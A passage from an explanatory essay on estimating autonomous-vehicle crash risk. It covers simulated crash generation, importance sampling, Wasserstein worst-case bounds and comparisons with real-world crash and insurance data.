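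That argument has a gap if the noise model treats errors at successive steps as independent. The search's reward does this by adding up their log-probabilities. The crashes required the perceived position to stay too far left for some time. Over 20 independent steps, the average error exceeds one standard deviation to the left about four times in a million. If a miscalibrated sensor instead has the same error throughout a run, this happens in 16 percent of runs, even though the sensor is no less accurate at any single step. The study does not examine how the simulation differs from reality.

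### Crashes in which nobody brakes

Before most real crashes, at least one driver notices the danger and reacts. In *Human Behavior-Informed Crash Scenario Generation with Real-World Crash Priors*, Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue that simulated crashes often lack this reaction. They divide the crash process into four stages: intention, risk awareness, emergency response and collision. In reconstructed real crashes, the emergency response makes up 32 percent of the process. In crashes from two existing generators, Strive and LD-scene, the other vehicles mostly kept accelerating towards the car under test and hardly responded to the emergency.

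Their own generator, CrashSim, retrieves a similar real crash and uses it to guide the simulated vehicles. This raises the share of emergency response from 12 percent to 22 percent, still well short of 32 percent. A second criticism is that generated crashes can misrepresent the real mix of crash types. When Peng and colleagues removed the component that interprets the scene and chooses a plausible conflict, the total variation distance from the real mix rose from 0.093 to 0.281. This means that 28 percent of the generated crashes would have to change type to match the real proportions, up from 9 percent with the full system. Even the full system produces too many lane-change crashes, because the recorded scenes it starts from contain many cars in adjacent lanes.

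Peng and colleagues used CrashSim to build a set of more than 4,000 crashes and near-crashes. The set separates good driving planners from bad ones much better than ordinary recordings do, but it does not estimate how often any planner would crash.

A defender of importance sampling could reply that the adversary is supposed to behave unnaturally and that the weights correct for this. If a driver would accelerate into a visible collision only one time in a billion under the nominal distribution, the resulting crash gets a tiny weight and hardly affects the estimate.

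The reply is right about the adversary, but it depends on the nominal model giving this behaviour the correct probability. Suppose someone cuts in dangerously in one drive out of 10,000, and nine in ten such drivers see the danger in time and swerve back. If the nominal model has no emergency response, all of these cut-ins end in a crash unless the car under test avoids them. The estimate can then be ten times too high even though every weight is correct for that model, and plain Monte Carlo would have the same error and take longer.

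The estimated failure probability can also be too low. A driver who brakes hard to avoid one collision may cause another with the car behind. A model without emergency braking never produces that second crash, so it makes a car that follows too closely look safer than it is.

The human-error model of Liu and colleagues lies somewhere in between. A driver who ignores a neighbouring vehicle does not respond to it until the lapse ends, so the assumed length of the lapse determines how late the driver brakes. Adjusting how often lapses occur can make the model produce the right number of crashes even if its drivers behave unrealistically before impact. The evaluator can check for this by weighting the crashes among simulated human drivers, then comparing how many involve emergency braking, and how hard the drivers brake, with reconstructions of real crashes.

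### The worst case among nearby models

An evaluator who does not trust the nominal distribution can compute a distributionally robust estimate, which is the highest failure probability among all distributions close to the nominal one. In the gust example, the evaluator could allow any constant gust probability from 0.08 to 0.12 and report the worst case, 4.07 × 10⁻⁴. This covers errors in a constant gust probability but not variation between windy and calm days, which gives a higher p even when the gust probability averages 0.1.

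Ahn, Chen and Zheng (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Rare-Event Simulation*, allow any distribution within a Wasserstein distance δ of the nominal one. The Wasserstein distance they use is the smallest root mean square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

The worst case has a simple form. Since only failures count, the most damaging change is to take the safe outcomes closest to failure and push them just over the boundary, continuing until the allowed movement runs out. The worst-case probability therefore equals the nominal probability of a larger failure region, which includes every outcome within some distance u of a real failure. If d(x) is the distance from x to the nearest failure, u satisfies

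average of d(x)² over nominal outcomes, counting only those with d(x) ≤ u = δ²

Importance sampling can estimate both this average and the probability of the enlarged region from the same samples.

The bound can be very conservative. In a two-dimensional test problem with normally distributed disturbances, the nearest failure is r standard deviations from the centre and δ is 0.001. The worst-case values below come from experiments by Ahn and colleagues, and the nominal values come from integrating the normal density over their failure region.

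| Distance r to the nearest failure | Nominal probability | Worst case | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.35 × 10⁻³ | 2.41 × 10⁻³ | 1.8 |
| 3 | 6.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.40 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.9 |
| 4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.31 × 10⁻⁵ | 20 |
| 5 | 8.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 3.08 × 10⁻⁶ | 360 |

In the last row, shifting about three outcomes in a million by a little over half a standard deviation uses the whole allowance. This raises the failure probability 360-fold, but it moves so few outcomes that no one could detect the change from ordinary data.

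Ahn and colleagues prove that, for large r, the worst-case failure probability cannot fall much below δ²/r², while the nominal probability falls far faster, roughly as exp(−r²/2). With δ at 0.001, the worst case drops below one in a billion only if every failure is more than about 30 standard deviations away. After a certain point, reducing the controller's nominal failure probability hardly improves the bound.

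A smaller δ tightens the bound, but the evaluator has to justify it. Shifting an entire distribution by 0.001 standard deviations gives a Wasserstein distance of exactly 0.001. Measuring the mean to that precision takes a million independent observations, without accounting for uncertainty in the distribution's shape. With a realistic amount of data, δ would have to be larger and the bound even looser.

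Ahn and colleagues' algorithm also requires normally distributed disturbances and a convex failure region, meaning that every point on a straight line between two failures is also a failure. A pendulum that can fall left or right violates this, because the point halfway between equal strong pushes to the left and right is no push at all. Their examples are the test problem above and losses on a portfolio of options.

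Restricting the allowed changes to ones that engineers consider possible, such as stronger winds or less attentive drivers, gives a more useful number. However, the worst case then covers only the errors someone thought of.

### What companies and regulators can check

Liu and colleagues argue that no systematic third-party programme exists for automated driving, so they propose their assessment as an independent test. Established ratings such as the New Car Assessment Program check whether a safety feature works in scenarios fixed in advance. Waymo, Cruise and Aurora have published accounts of their internal safety processes, but Liu and colleagues say the details of such companies' test protocols are largely inaccessible. An outsider therefore has little basis for judging the nominal distribution behind a company's simulated failure rate. The US Department of Transportation partly funded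 their work, but this does not mean it endorsed the method.

For cars already in service, evaluators can count real crashes. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reviews several such comparisons. One found that Waymo's cars had 55 percent fewer police-reported crashes than human drivers over 7.1 million miles, and 80 percent fewer crashes with reported injuries. Another used insurance claims and found 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than for drivers overall. These numbers include the effects of perception, weather and the behaviour of real people. They still need some modelling, since the first comparison corrected the human crash rate for vehicle type, road type and unreported crashes.

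Such counts can also test a simulated estimate. If a developer predicts one crash per million miles before deployment and the true rate is ten, 7.1 million miles should produce about 71 crashes instead of 7, which would clearly expose the error. The same check fails for deaths because, at the human rate of 1.1 per 100 million miles, only 0.08 deaths are expected over that distance. A fleet with no deaths could therefore be much safer than human drivers or several times as dangerous.
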